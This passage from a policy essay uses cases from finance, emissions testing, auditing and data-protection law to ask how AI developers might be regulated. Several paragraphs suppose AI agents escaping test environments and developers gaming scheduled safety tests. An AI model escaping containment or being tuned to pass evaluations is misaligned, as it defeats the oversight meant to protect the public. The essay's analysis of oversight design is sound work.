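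### How Lehman Brothers made $50 billion disappear

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, used an accounting test to make itself look less indebted. It started from the repo, an ordinary form of borrowing in which a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later for slightly more. The contract describes a sale, but the deal works like a loan, and accountants normally record it as one. The securities stay on the bank's balance sheet and the cash appears as a debt.

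Accounting rules required that treatment if the bank kept effective control of the securities. One condition for control was that the bank had received enough cash to buy replacements if the other side failed to return them. The guidance gave deals with securities worth about 102% of the cash as examples that clearly met this condition. In deals its bankers called Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash. It reasoned that this left it with too little cash to buy replacements, so it had lost control and could record the deals as sales.

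The table shows both kinds of deal for an imaginary bank with $20 billion of its own capital, ignoring interest. In each deal, the bank raises $50 billion and uses it to pay off other debts just before the quarter ends.

| Stage | Assets and debts, ordinary repo | Assets ÷ capital | Assets and debts, Repo 105 | Assets ÷ capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | $400bn, $380bn | 20 | $400bn, $380bn | 20 |
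| Cash arrives | $450bn, $430bn | 22.5 | $400bn, $380bn | 20 |
| Bank pays off other debts | $400bn, $380bn | 20 | $350bn, $330bn | **17.5** |
| Bank borrows again and buys the securities back | $400bn, $380bn | 20 | $400bn, $380bn | 20 |

In the second row of the Repo 105 column, the bank replaces $52.5 billion of securities on its balance sheet with $50 billion of cash and a right, worth $2.5 billion, to buy the securities back cheaply. It publishes the figures in the third row, and a few days later its balance sheet is the same as it was at the start.

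Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman had moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet this way at the end of May 2008. Lehman reported assets of 12.1 times its capital, on its preferred measure, when the figure would otherwise have been 13.9. It used Repo 105 to make its debt look lower, even though this cost more than ordinary repos.

Valukas found enough evidence to support claims that Lehman's executives and its auditor, Ernst & Young, had failed to tell investors about the practice. He did not decide whether Lehman had passed the accounting test, but a general duty not to mislead investors could apply even if it had. The American accounting board removed the condition about replacement cash in 2011, after Lehman had collapsed. Ernst & Young denied wrongdoing and paid $10 million in 2015 to settle a suit by New York's attorney general.

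### Do precise accounting rules encourage this?

One case can't show whether precise rules generally make accounts more misleading, but Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis tested the idea in experiments with experienced finance executives, published in 2011. The executives had to decide how to record a lease. At the time, American rules treated a lease as a purchase, with a matching debt, if it covered at least 75% of the asset's useful life. A company could keep the debt off its balance sheet by signing a lease for 74%. Some executives applied a precise rule like this, and others applied a vaguer standard about who really bore the risks and rewards of ownership.

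Executives who applied the vaguer requirement were less likely to choose the accounting treatment that hid the debt. A strong audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts, restrained the executives who had a precise requirement but made little difference to the others. The likely explanation is that an executive can cite a number to defend a decision, while someone without one worries about having to justify the decision later. But the executives in the experiment had no bonus or share price at stake and no lawyer advising them, so a real company might exploit vagueness more readily.

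Precise rules do seem to give companies the legal protection they hope for. In a 2012 study, Dain Donelson, John McInnis and Richard Mergenthaler found that shareholders sued less often over accounting errors when the requirement the company had broken was detailed and full of numerical thresholds, even though such breaches should have been easier to prove. Once shareholders did sue, the type of requirement had no clear effect on whether the case was dismissed or settled. The study looked only at companies that had broken a requirement, so its results don't cover companies like Lehman that plan their transactions around one.

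### Banks that estimated their own risks

Bank regulators have also tried the opposite approach, relying on each bank's own assessment. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so they can absorb losses. Under the simpler method in international rules, a bank needed €8 million of capital for every €100 million it lent to companies without a credit rating. From 2007, the Basel II rules allowed banks in Germany to use their own models instead. A bank estimated how likely each borrower was to default, and a formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement. If the estimate halved the requirement, the bank needed only €4 million.

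The formula was a fixed rule, but the bank used its own judgement to set the most important number in it, subject to its supervisor's approval. A careful bank could use everything it knew about a borrower, but every bank also had a reason to make its borrowers look safe.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared the default rates German banks had estimated for their loans with the actual rates. The banks had moved their loans onto the new system in stages, so at any given time a bank held some loans under its own models and some under the fixed method. In an early version of the study, the default rate on loans under the models was 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had estimated. These loans defaulted more often than loans under the fixed method, even though they required less capital. A recession would have hit both groups of loans, so although it can make an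 honest estimate too low, it wouldn't by itself explain why loans under the models defaulted more often.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated to the regulator, which suggests that their loan officers knew these loans were riskier than reported. Behn and his colleagues also found that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it. Large banks benefited at the expense of small ones, which could rarely afford to build the models.

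International regulators agreed in 2017 to combine the two methods. Banks may still use their own models, but their total requirement can't fall below 72.5% of the amount set by the fixed method. If a bank's requirement were €40 million under its own models and €80 million under the fixed method, it would have to hold €58 million of capital. The floor limits how much a bank can gain by underestimating its risk, but it also raises the requirement for an honest bank with unusually safe loans.

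### Northern Rock and supervision by principle

The strongest case against open standards in finance comes from the United Kingdom. Its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), preferred broad principles to detailed rules in the years before the financial crisis. One principle required every firm to "maintain adequate financial resources". Northern Rock, a fast-growing mortgage bank, raised most of its money from investors who could stop lending to it at short notice. When they stopped in August 2007, it could not replace the money. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings, in the first run on a British bank in more than a century.

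In a review published in March 2008, the FSA's internal auditors found that supervisors had not pressed Northern Rock's managers about the weakness of its business model, that too few people worked on the bank, and that senior staff had not checked the supervisors' work properly. The supervisors had lengthened the interval between full assessments of the bank to three years and had not set it a programme for reducing its risks. The auditors thought other banks had received closer attention.

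On that account, the FSA failed mainly because it did not apply its principles. But outsiders would have struggled to notice, because they could not check whether a bank's resources were "adequate" in the way they might have checked its cash against a fixed minimum. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in 2009 that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". His remark does not describe Northern Rock well, since the bank had been fairly open about how it raised its money.

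A bright-line rule would have helped only if it had measured the right thing. Northern Rock met its capital requirements but lacked cash. In June 2007 the FSA approved the bank's use of its own risk models, which was expected to lower those requirements, and in July the bank raised its dividend by about 30%. Regulators later agreed on a fixed limit for liquidity too, requiring a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

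### What carries over to AI developers?

Frontier developers would probably value a safe harbour at least as much as mortgage lenders did. The lenders changed their business to avoid lawsuits before any were filed, with likely damages of about $50,000 a loan. A developer could face far larger awards and has even less case law to go on. A lender can reject one borrower and lend to the next, but a frontier developer can't easily give up a model that its whole business depends on. It is more likely to change the model, its paperwork or its release plans to meet the safe harbour's conditions, much as borrowers made larger down payments to get under the 43% limit.

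Lehman's accounts show the risk of fixed reporting dates. If a developer must describe its models and safeguards every six months, on a date it knows in advance, it could improve its practices just before the report and relax them afterwards. A regulator could reduce that risk by asking for averages over the whole period or by checking on random days. Executives' share plans show that gaps in a rule can also last a long time. Sixteen years passed between a published warning and a repair, which would be far too slow for AI.

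Finance differs most from frontier AI in how often things go wrong. Enough of the millions of mortgages fail each year for economists to learn within a few years whether 43% was a good limit. Frequent defaults also let Behn and his colleagues catch banks understating their risks. If a bank estimates that 1% of its 10,000 borrowers will default and the true figure is 2%, it should see about 200 defaults instead of 100, which is too large a difference to be chance.

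If AI developers put the chance of a severe accident at 0.1% for each major release, but the true figure is 1%, then with 20 releases a year there would be an 82% chance of a year without one, compared with 98% if the developers were right. Several years without a severe accident would be little help in telling which figure was correct, and the accident that finally showed which was correct might be a catastrophe. Regulators can learn faster from smaller failures, such as agents escaping from a test environment, if developers report them all, but they would still have to assume that small failures predict large ones.

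Because there are few AI developers, a regulator could examine every major release and would have less need for simple proxies such as a debt ratio. Mortgage regulators can't examine every loan. But the FSA had only a limited number of large banks to watch and still gave too little attention to Northern Rock.

Banks also had a reason to estimate their risks accurately that AI developers partly lack. A bank loses money when a borrower defaults, so the German banks charged more interest to protect themselves, even while they gave the regulator lower estimates. Most of the losses from an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than the developer. A developer that tests its own models and gains from a reassuring result may therefore have less commercial reason than a bank to find out the true risk, even for its private use.

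## What did fixed limits and tests do in environmental regulation?

Most of the harm from exhaust fumes and factory smoke falls on people other than the polluter, so a polluter, like an AI developer, has little commercial reason to find out how much harm it causes. Regulators have to make polluters measure it, and have mostly done so with numerical limits and set tests. Researchers have since compared many of the results with fuel records, satellite data and surprise visits, and found that this kind of bright-line rule has produced both very misleading figures and very reliable ones.

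### A driving test that carmakers could prepare for

Until 2017, carmakers in Europe tested new models on the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver drove the car on rollers through a published series of speeds and accelerations. The testers captured the exhaust and used it to calculate how much fuel the car had burned. In a separate "coast-down" test, they let the car slow down freely to measure how much the air and tyres slowed it.

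Every car did the same drive in the test, so buyers and officials could compare the results. But each carmaker also knew exactly what its car would have to do. As Reynaert and Sallee explain in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2019), companies taped over the seams in the bodywork, took off the side mirrors, over-inflated the tyres and removed optional equipment. They could also tune the engine to run efficiently at the test speeds. The rules didn't expressly forbid modified test cars, and the carmakers paid the laboratories that tested their cars.

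For years little depended on a car's fuel rating. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each company's new cars, which depend directly on how much fuel the cars burn. A carmaker that changed nothing could expect an average fine of €1,250 per car.

Reynaert and Sallee checked the ratings against records from a Dutch fuel-card company, whose customers typed in their mileage whenever they filled up. The data covered 266,000 drivers and 24 million fill-ups. For each car, they calculated

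*gap = (fuel used on the road − official fuel use) ÷ official fuel use.*

The average gap between a car's rated and actual fuel consumption rose from about 12% for cars released in 1998 to almost 55% for those released in 2014. A car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres that really used 6 would have a gap of 50%. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel consumption since the policy began was false.

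Most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could explain a large gap, but not why it grew. The increase appeared at every major carmaker and remained after Reynaert and Sallee allowed for the model, the season and the distance driven. The limit applied to the whole industry, leaving no unregulated carmakers for comparison, so their main evidence that the policy caused the increase is its timing.

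### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen broke the law to pass American tests for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. Its diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The steering wheel's position helped reveal a test because nobody steers a car while its wheels turn on rollers.

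In normal driving, the Volkswagen cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015) reported that the software was in nearly half a million American cars. Officials began investigating after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), measured exhaust from cars on the road in 2014, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The laboratory test alone might never have exposed the software, since it was designed to pass that test.

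### Who gains from gaming?

Reynaert and Sallee used a model of the Dutch car market to estimate who would gain if companies gamed their fuel ratings. They imagined a rule requiring each carmaker to cut its average rating by 5%. A company that complied by selling more efficient cars would have to change its prices to steer buyers towards them, and the median price would rise by €1,860. If all the companies gamed the test instead, buyers would be about €215 per household better off. They would gain €232 from lower prices but lose an average of €17 because false ratings would lead some people to choose the wrong car.

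Gaming would harm the public, because average fuel consumption would be 6.3% higher than under honest compliance and people would buy more cars. If fuel-saving technology was cheap, gaming would also cost buyers €375 per household, because honest compliance would have given them cars whose fuel savings outweighed their higher price.

Competition gives companies a reason to game tests. In the simulations, a carmaker that stayed honest while all its rivals gamed the test lost 16% of its profit, and one that gamed it alone gained 38%. Buyers who benefit from gaming have little reason to complain about it, even if they find out. An AI developer's customers might likewise not complain about a weak safety test that let them have a new model sooner.

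### After Europe added road tests

European limits on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars fell from 0.50 grams per kilometre in 2000 to 0.18 in 2009. But when researchers measured emissions from passing cars at the roadside, they found that diesel cars built to the 2009 standard, "Euro 5", emitted almost as much nitrogen oxides as those built to the "Euro 2" standard of the 1990s, as ICCT reported in *Determination of real-world emissions from passenger vehicles using remote sensing data* (2018).

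From September 2017, new models also had to pass a test on real roads with portable measuring equipment. Traffic, hills and weather vary from trip to trip, so engineers can't tune a car for a known sequence of speeds, though they do know the permitted range of temperatures and driving styles. At first, a car could pass while emitting 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Still, the JRC, the European Commission's research service, found that cars approved under the road test emitted substantially less nitrogen oxide than earlier ones. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2018) objected that many of the new models were still not clean, particularly when customers drove them. Both findings could be true, because a car can be much cleaner than its predecessor and still pollute heavily in conditions the test doesn't cover.

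For carbon dioxide, the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test but no road test, and the results have been less encouraging. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, used fuel consumption that drivers reported on a German website to estimate the gap between official and real-world emissions. The gap was 4% in 2001 and about 37% in 2016. It fell to about 8% in 2018 under the new test and then started to grow again.

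New cars have also had to carry fuel meters since 2021. The meters show a gap of 18% for cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, registered in 2021, and 19% for those registered in 2023. The website gives only 11% to 12% for the same years, so much of the difference from 2018 comes from how the gap is measured.

Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value, mainly because the official calculation assumed that owners would drive on electricity much more than they do. A fixed formula can therefore be badly wrong even if every carmaker follows it honestly. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average for all new cars fell by 28%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15%, and that this drop was due to electric cars. Emissions from cars with combustion engines fell by just 1%.

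Accurate emissions measurements are of limited use if legislators choose not to act on them. The EU plans to correct the plug-in formula further in 2027, but according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026), a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend later corrections. Reynaert (2020) concluded that politics shaped the original carbon dioxide standard and its weak enforcement.

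### Cleaner air every sixth day

American counties can prepare for some air-quality measurements just as carmakers prepared for their tests. The EPA limits fine particles in outdoor air. If a county exceeds the limit, its factories face stricter rules and its government can lose federal money for roads. Staff usually have to collect filters and analyse them in a laboratory, so the EPA lets many monitoring sites save money by measuring on only one day in six. It publishes the dates before the year begins.

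Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to estimate particle pollution near 1,193 of these sites on both monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. This difference is probably a response to the monitoring schedule, because hardly anything else that affects air quality follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no such gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap around a six-day site disappeared when the site closed.

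Even a 1.6% gap can decide whether a county complies. Suppose the annual limit is 15 micrograms per cubic metre and the air averages 15.2 on unmonitored days. If the air is 1.6% cleaner on monitored days, the county reports 14.96 and complies, although its true average is 15.16. The gap was also largest when it was most useful for compliance, exceeding 7% after a month in which average pollution had been above the annual limit. It was close to zero when the air had been clean.

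Local governments seem to be partly responsible. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Gaps were also larger in counties with many wood-product factories, which often have spare capacity and can move production to another day. But satellite data can't show who cut back. The satellite also takes only one reading each morning, covering the whole column of air above an area about six miles across, so it doesn't measure exactly what people breathe.

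Measuring more often seems to help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Daily measurement would cost about $41,000 per site each year instead of $21,000, or about $12 million more across the network. Random dates might be cheaper, but local officials would need some notice to collect the filters and could tell polluters the dates.

Officials can also skip pollution measurements. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) compared gaps in monitoring data with local pollution warnings. They found 14 metropolitan areas where groups of monitors recorded less often when the government expected bad air.

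### A limit that worked

The US Acid Rain Program is the best example of a successful fixed limit. Congress created it in 1990 to roughly halve sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. Each plant needs one permit, called an allowance, for every ton it emits. The government issues a limited number, and companies can trade them. The programme covered the dirtiest plants from 1995 and nearly all large ones from 2000.

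Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reported in 2013 that power plants' emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though coal plants generated 25% more electricity. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming more attractive. To allow for this, Denny Ellerman and his colleagues estimated what the plants would have emitted without the programme. They still credited it with cutting emissions by roughly 4 million tons a year in its early years.

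Plants continuously measure the gas in their own chimneys, and the owners send the EPA hourly figures. The owners have to calibrate the monitors every day and regularly test them against separate equipment. If a monitor breaks down, the owner has to fill in the missing hours with deliberately high estimates, which get higher the more often the monitor fails. A plant that stops measuring therefore usually has to give up more allowances. This removes the advantage of not measuring, which Mu and colleagues suspected some local governments of exploiting. A plant without enough allowances automatically owes a fine, without anyone having to prove that it was careless. The fine was originally $2,000 a ton, when an allowance typically cost less than $200.

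Satellite measurements broadly confirm the reported cuts. In 2011 Vitali Fioletov and his colleagues found that sulphur dioxide around large American coal plants had fallen by about 40% in three years, compared with a reported cut of 46%.

But continuous monitors are not enough by themselves. When China tightened its limits for coal plants in 2014, the plants' monitors showed large reductions in emissions. Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond found that satellite data did not confirm these reductions in the regions with the strictest limits, where plants had the most reason to report false figures.

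Even an accurate count of tons measures harm imperfectly, because a ton of emissions does more damage near a city. Ron Chan and his colleagues estimated that trading had moved emissions towards more populated areas by 2002, and that damage to health that year was $2.4 billion higher than it would have been under the same programme without trading.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat used auditors instead of permanent monitors, requiring its more polluting factories to hire a private firm to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it for two years and left the rest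 under the old system.

Under the old system, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably skipped some measurements. Under the new system, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning the factory. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. Auditors in the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and those in the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

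Duflo and colleagues also sent the checkers to factories under the old system. The table shows the results there for particles in boiler smoke.

| Result | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Within the limit, but by no more than a quarter | 73% | 19% |

Auditors apparently preferred a figure just inside the limit because it attracted no attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

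Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty factories under the old system also make the average effect look larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

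The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which stayed over the legal limits, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. These factories risked the most from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme pollution. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories. Honest audits might achieve much less where the regulator rarely punishes anyone.

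Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. They added a bonus for accuracy a year later, and reported pollution jumped when it began, which suggests the bonus had a separate effect. Anthropic's suggestion that the government assign the best evaluators at random would copy only part of this design.

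### Two oil disasters

An oil platform can operate for decades without a major explosion, so regulators can't measure its safety the way they measure smoke from a chimney. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that the platform's system of written work permits had broken down. A government inspector had visited only weeks earlier and found little wrong. Cullen called the official inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety.

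Cullen thought that British regulations prescribed too many particular solutions and did too little to make companies look for their own hazards. He recommended the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an operator has identified the major hazards and made the risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Britain already used a similar method for nuclear sites and large chemical plants, and every offshore operator has had to write a safety case since the 1990s. The quoted phrase is an open standard, but the operator can't wait for a court to interpret it, because a regulator must accept the case before the platform may run. Some AI developers have since adapted the idea for their models.

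The United States continued to rely mainly on detailed rules. On 20 April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in the country's history. The crew had misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed. A presidential commission found that federal rules neither required this test nor explained how to interpret it. It also found that inspectors lacked training and resources, and that their agency had a conflict of interest because it collected revenue from drilling. It recommended adding an approach similar to the North Sea's safety cases.

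The commission reported that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in US waters were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked as those in European waters. But this is weak evidence for safety cases. Many offshore deaths come from falls, lifting accidents and helicopter crashes, so the death rate is a poor measure of blowout risk. The two regions also differ in the work they do and how they count deaths.

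Britain had also made many other changes after Piper Alpha. It moved responsibility for offshore safety from the department that promoted oil production to the Health and Safety Executive, its general workplace safety regulator, and companies spent heavily on fire protection. In 1989 Britain adopted a bright-line rule requiring emergency shut-off valves on pipelines. An accepted safety case also did not guarantee a safe platform. When the Health and Safety Executive inspected about 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found widespread problems with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment.

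### When were the measurements honest?

Fixed limits applied to European cars, American power plants and Gujarat's factories, so the form of the law can't explain why some of the pollution figures were reliable and others were not. The way pollution was measured varied much more across the three cases.

| Case | What was measured? | Could the polluter prepare? | Who checked? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
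| European fuel ratings | A drive in a laboratory | Yes | Laboratories paid by carmakers | About 65% of the improvement was false |
| US particles, one day in six | Outdoor air | Yes | State and local agencies | More pollution on unmonitored days |
| US sulphur dioxide | Chimney gas, all the time | No | The EPA, using data from plants | Large cuts, broadly confirmed by satellite |
| Gujarat, old system | Air and water pollution | Yes | Auditors chosen by the factory | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
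| Gujarat, new system | Air and water pollution | Yes for audits, no for repeat checks | Randomly assigned auditors, plus checkers | About 80% fewer false reports |

Measurements were most reliable when they were close to the actual harm, when polluters could not prepare for them, and when someone independent checked the results. Gujarat's old system measured the right pollutants but failed because the auditors depended on the factories for work. The power plants run their own monitors, but they also face outside checks and are monitored every day, so they cannot wait for an unmonitored day to pollute more.

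Random checks seem better at deterring false reports than at finding the most dangerous sites. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, Duflo and her colleagues doubled the number of inspections and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, because random visits caught fewer of the worst polluters than visits the inspectors chose themselves.

For AI, the hardest of these conditions to meet is measuring the harm directly. A regulator could monitor how a model behaves in ordinary use, much as Europe's fuel meters record ordinary driving. But severe accidents are too rare to measure that way. For catastrophic risks, the regulator would have to rely on tests or the developer's own safety argument, so it would be even more important that whoever checks them is independent.

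## What did data-protection law get from open duties and from safe harbours?

American hospitals can choose between a bright-line rule and an open standard when they share patients' records. The choice comes from the Privacy Rule, a set of federal regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. These regulations limit what hospitals, doctors and insurers may do with information that identifies a patient. The limits no longer apply to a record once they have "de-identified" it by either method.

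### Two ways to de-identify a health record

Under the safe harbour, the holder of the data removes 18 kinds of identifier, according to guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The list includes names, telephone numbers, full-face photographs and any date more exact than a year. The holder may keep the first three digits of a patient's five-digit ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. The holder must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

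Under the other route, expert determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge decides that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the analysis. HHS gives no number for "very small" because the risk depends on who will receive the data and what else they can look up. An expert might approve releasing exact admission dates to a researcher who has signed an agreement not to identify anyone, but not on a public website.

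Krzyzanowski and Manson (2022), in *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, call the list the de facto standard and say that holders seldom use the expert route because it is ambiguous, doesn't specify the paperwork and puts great pressure on the expert. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) adds that the list reduces legal liability and risk to a holder's reputation because the law sets it, while the expert route needs scarce skills and agreed standards. Neither review gives figures for how often holders use each route. The list also removes dates and places that a researcher studying the local spread of a disease needs. Holders that choose it anyway give something up for certainty, as the mortgage lenders did.

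### What the list misses

The list is largely a response to one attack. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter roll for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and compared it with hospital records that had no names on them. Sweeney found the governor's medical records by matching birth date, sex and ZIP code, and mailed them to him. Krzyzanowski and Manson recount that officials proposed in 1999 to remove every location smaller than a state, but allowed the first three digits of ZIP codes after researchers objected.

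The list works well against that attack. HHS cites estimates that a full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half of US residents, while birth year, sex and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%.

Medical records contain much more than those three facts, however. Suppose 20,000 people live in a three-digit ZIP area, spread evenly over two sexes and 80 birth years, so that about 125 people share each combination. Now add three unrelated facts that each apply to one person in ten, such as a common illness or operation. The expected number of people who fit the record is

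*125 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.125.*

Anyone who fits is therefore probably the only person who does. None of the three facts is on the list, and an employer or neighbour might know all of them.

The Privacy Rule has two provisions for such cases. The last item on its list of identifiers covers any other "unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", and a holder with actual knowledge that a patient is identifiable loses the safe harbour. HHS gives the example of a record that lists a patient's occupation as former president of the state university. But it also says that a holder doesn't gain actual knowledge merely by reading studies on how to re-identify such data. A hospital that tests its own data and identifies a patient would therefore lose its protection until it fixed the problem, while one that never tests would keep it. A safe harbour for AI developers that excluded only known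 dangers would give them the same reason not to test for unknown ones.

### How often can someone identify a patient?

Few researchers have tried to re-identify people in data that met the legal requirements. Of six known attacks on health data, only one was on data de-identified to an existing standard, according to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*. That attack re-identified two of about 15,000 patients, a rate of 0.00013. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* explains that a successful attack on badly prepared data doesn't show whether a proper method works. In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013), for example, Sweeney matched 35 of 81 newspaper stories about accidents and illnesses to individual hospital records, but the state was exempt from HIPAA and had released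 more detail than HIPAA's safe-harbour list allows.

The low figure doesn't hold for every dataset that follows the list. In 2017 Sweeney and colleagues named about a quarter of the participants they tested from a Californian study of household pollution, even with the data cut down to what the safe harbour permits. The records described people's homes, which anyone can look up in public property records, and the list didn't cover those details because it was written with hospital bills in mind.

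Experts have a mixed record too. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes how statisticians prepared the insurance claims of 113,000 patients for a public competition. They measured the risk of re-identification and blurred the data until that risk was acceptable. A simulated attack could then correctly identify 0.84% of the patients, or about 950 people. Harvard specialists judged that students in data from the online-course provider edX were unlikely to be identified. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) says their work arguably met HIPAA's expert standard, but it also reports identifying three students through LinkedIn.

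These results don't show that one route is safer overall, because the datasets and attacks were so different. But the expert route leaves more evidence. An expert has to write down who might attack the data and how, and HHS can ask to see the analysis, while a hospital that follows the list can show only that it deleted the right columns.

### "Reasonable" security in court

Data security outside health care has mostly depended on an open standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" business practices, and since 2005 it has used that power against companies that fail to take reasonable care of customers' data. Most of these companies settled, typically agreeing to a comprehensive security plan and 20 years of outside monitoring, according to Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority*.

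The hotel group Wyndham fought instead. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million of fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers as readable text and had no firewalls at critical points in its network. At one hotel, the username and password for software made by a company called Micros were both "micros".

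Wyndham argued that the FTC had never specified which security measures the law required, so punishing the company would violate its constitutional right to fair notice. It said fair notice meant knowing the FTC's requirements with "ascertainable certainty". In a brief supporting the appeal, business groups asked for clarity about "commercially reasonable" security, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *FTC v. Wyndham Hotels Resorts LLC*.

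The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Companies can demand that degree of certainty when judges defer to an agency's reading of the law, but Wyndham had insisted there was no FTC reading to defer to. Wyndham was therefore entitled only to notice of what the statute meant, and the statute requires weighing the harm to consumers against the benefits of the practice. The judges added that a business facing a civil claim has no right to "such precision as would eliminate all close calls". Montana's drivers got more protection against a vague law because they faced criminal punishment.

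The judges also doubted that this was a borderline case. In a 2007 checklist, the FTC had advised against many of Wyndham's alleged practices, and it had already brought similar complaints against other companies. The judges thought Wyndham should have realised after the second break-in that a court might find its security inadequate, but they did not decide whether it was.

An AI developer would probably also fail if it argued that nobody had told it which tests reasonable care required. Official guidance, complaints against its competitors and its own earlier incidents could all count as notice. If its agents had already escaped from a test environment, it could hardly say it didn't know a court would expect better containment. Ignoring voluntary guidance can therefore count against a company, even if following it gives no legal protection.

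Wyndham eventually got something like a bright line. Its December 2015 settlement with the FTC let it satisfy the main security requirement by passing an annual audit against the payment-card industry's technical standard.

### An order to be reasonable

LabMD, a small medical laboratory, had more success. Its billing manager had installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, which exposed a file of patients' personal information. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018), another federal appeals court assumed that LabMD's carelessness was unfair but threw out the order as too vague to enforce.

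The judges imagined what would happen if the FTC accused LabMD of disobeying the order. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme needed some measure, x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert would disagree. The judge could not use the order to decide who was right, even though each day of disobedience could cost LabMD up to $41,484. If the judge required x and it proved inadequate, the FTC could return to ask for y and then z, until the court was managing LabMD's business. The judges suggested that a narrow order to stop employees installing unauthorised programs might have been enforceable.

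The decision put most of the FTC's existing data-security orders in doubt because they contained similar wording, as Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out. The FTC then began to write more specific orders that required measures such as encryption and yearly staff training.

*LabMD* limits what a regulator can demand after winning a case against a developer under a duty of reasonable care. A court may find the developer careless without any list of required precautions, but an order about its future conduct has to be specific. The regulator must then write what amounts to a bright-line rule for one company, which takes enough technical knowledge to choose the right requirements. *LabMD* doesn't bind the California court hearing the attorney general's case against OpenAI, but OpenAI could still object that an order simply telling it to test its agents safely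 is too vague.

### Do state safe harbours prevent breaches?

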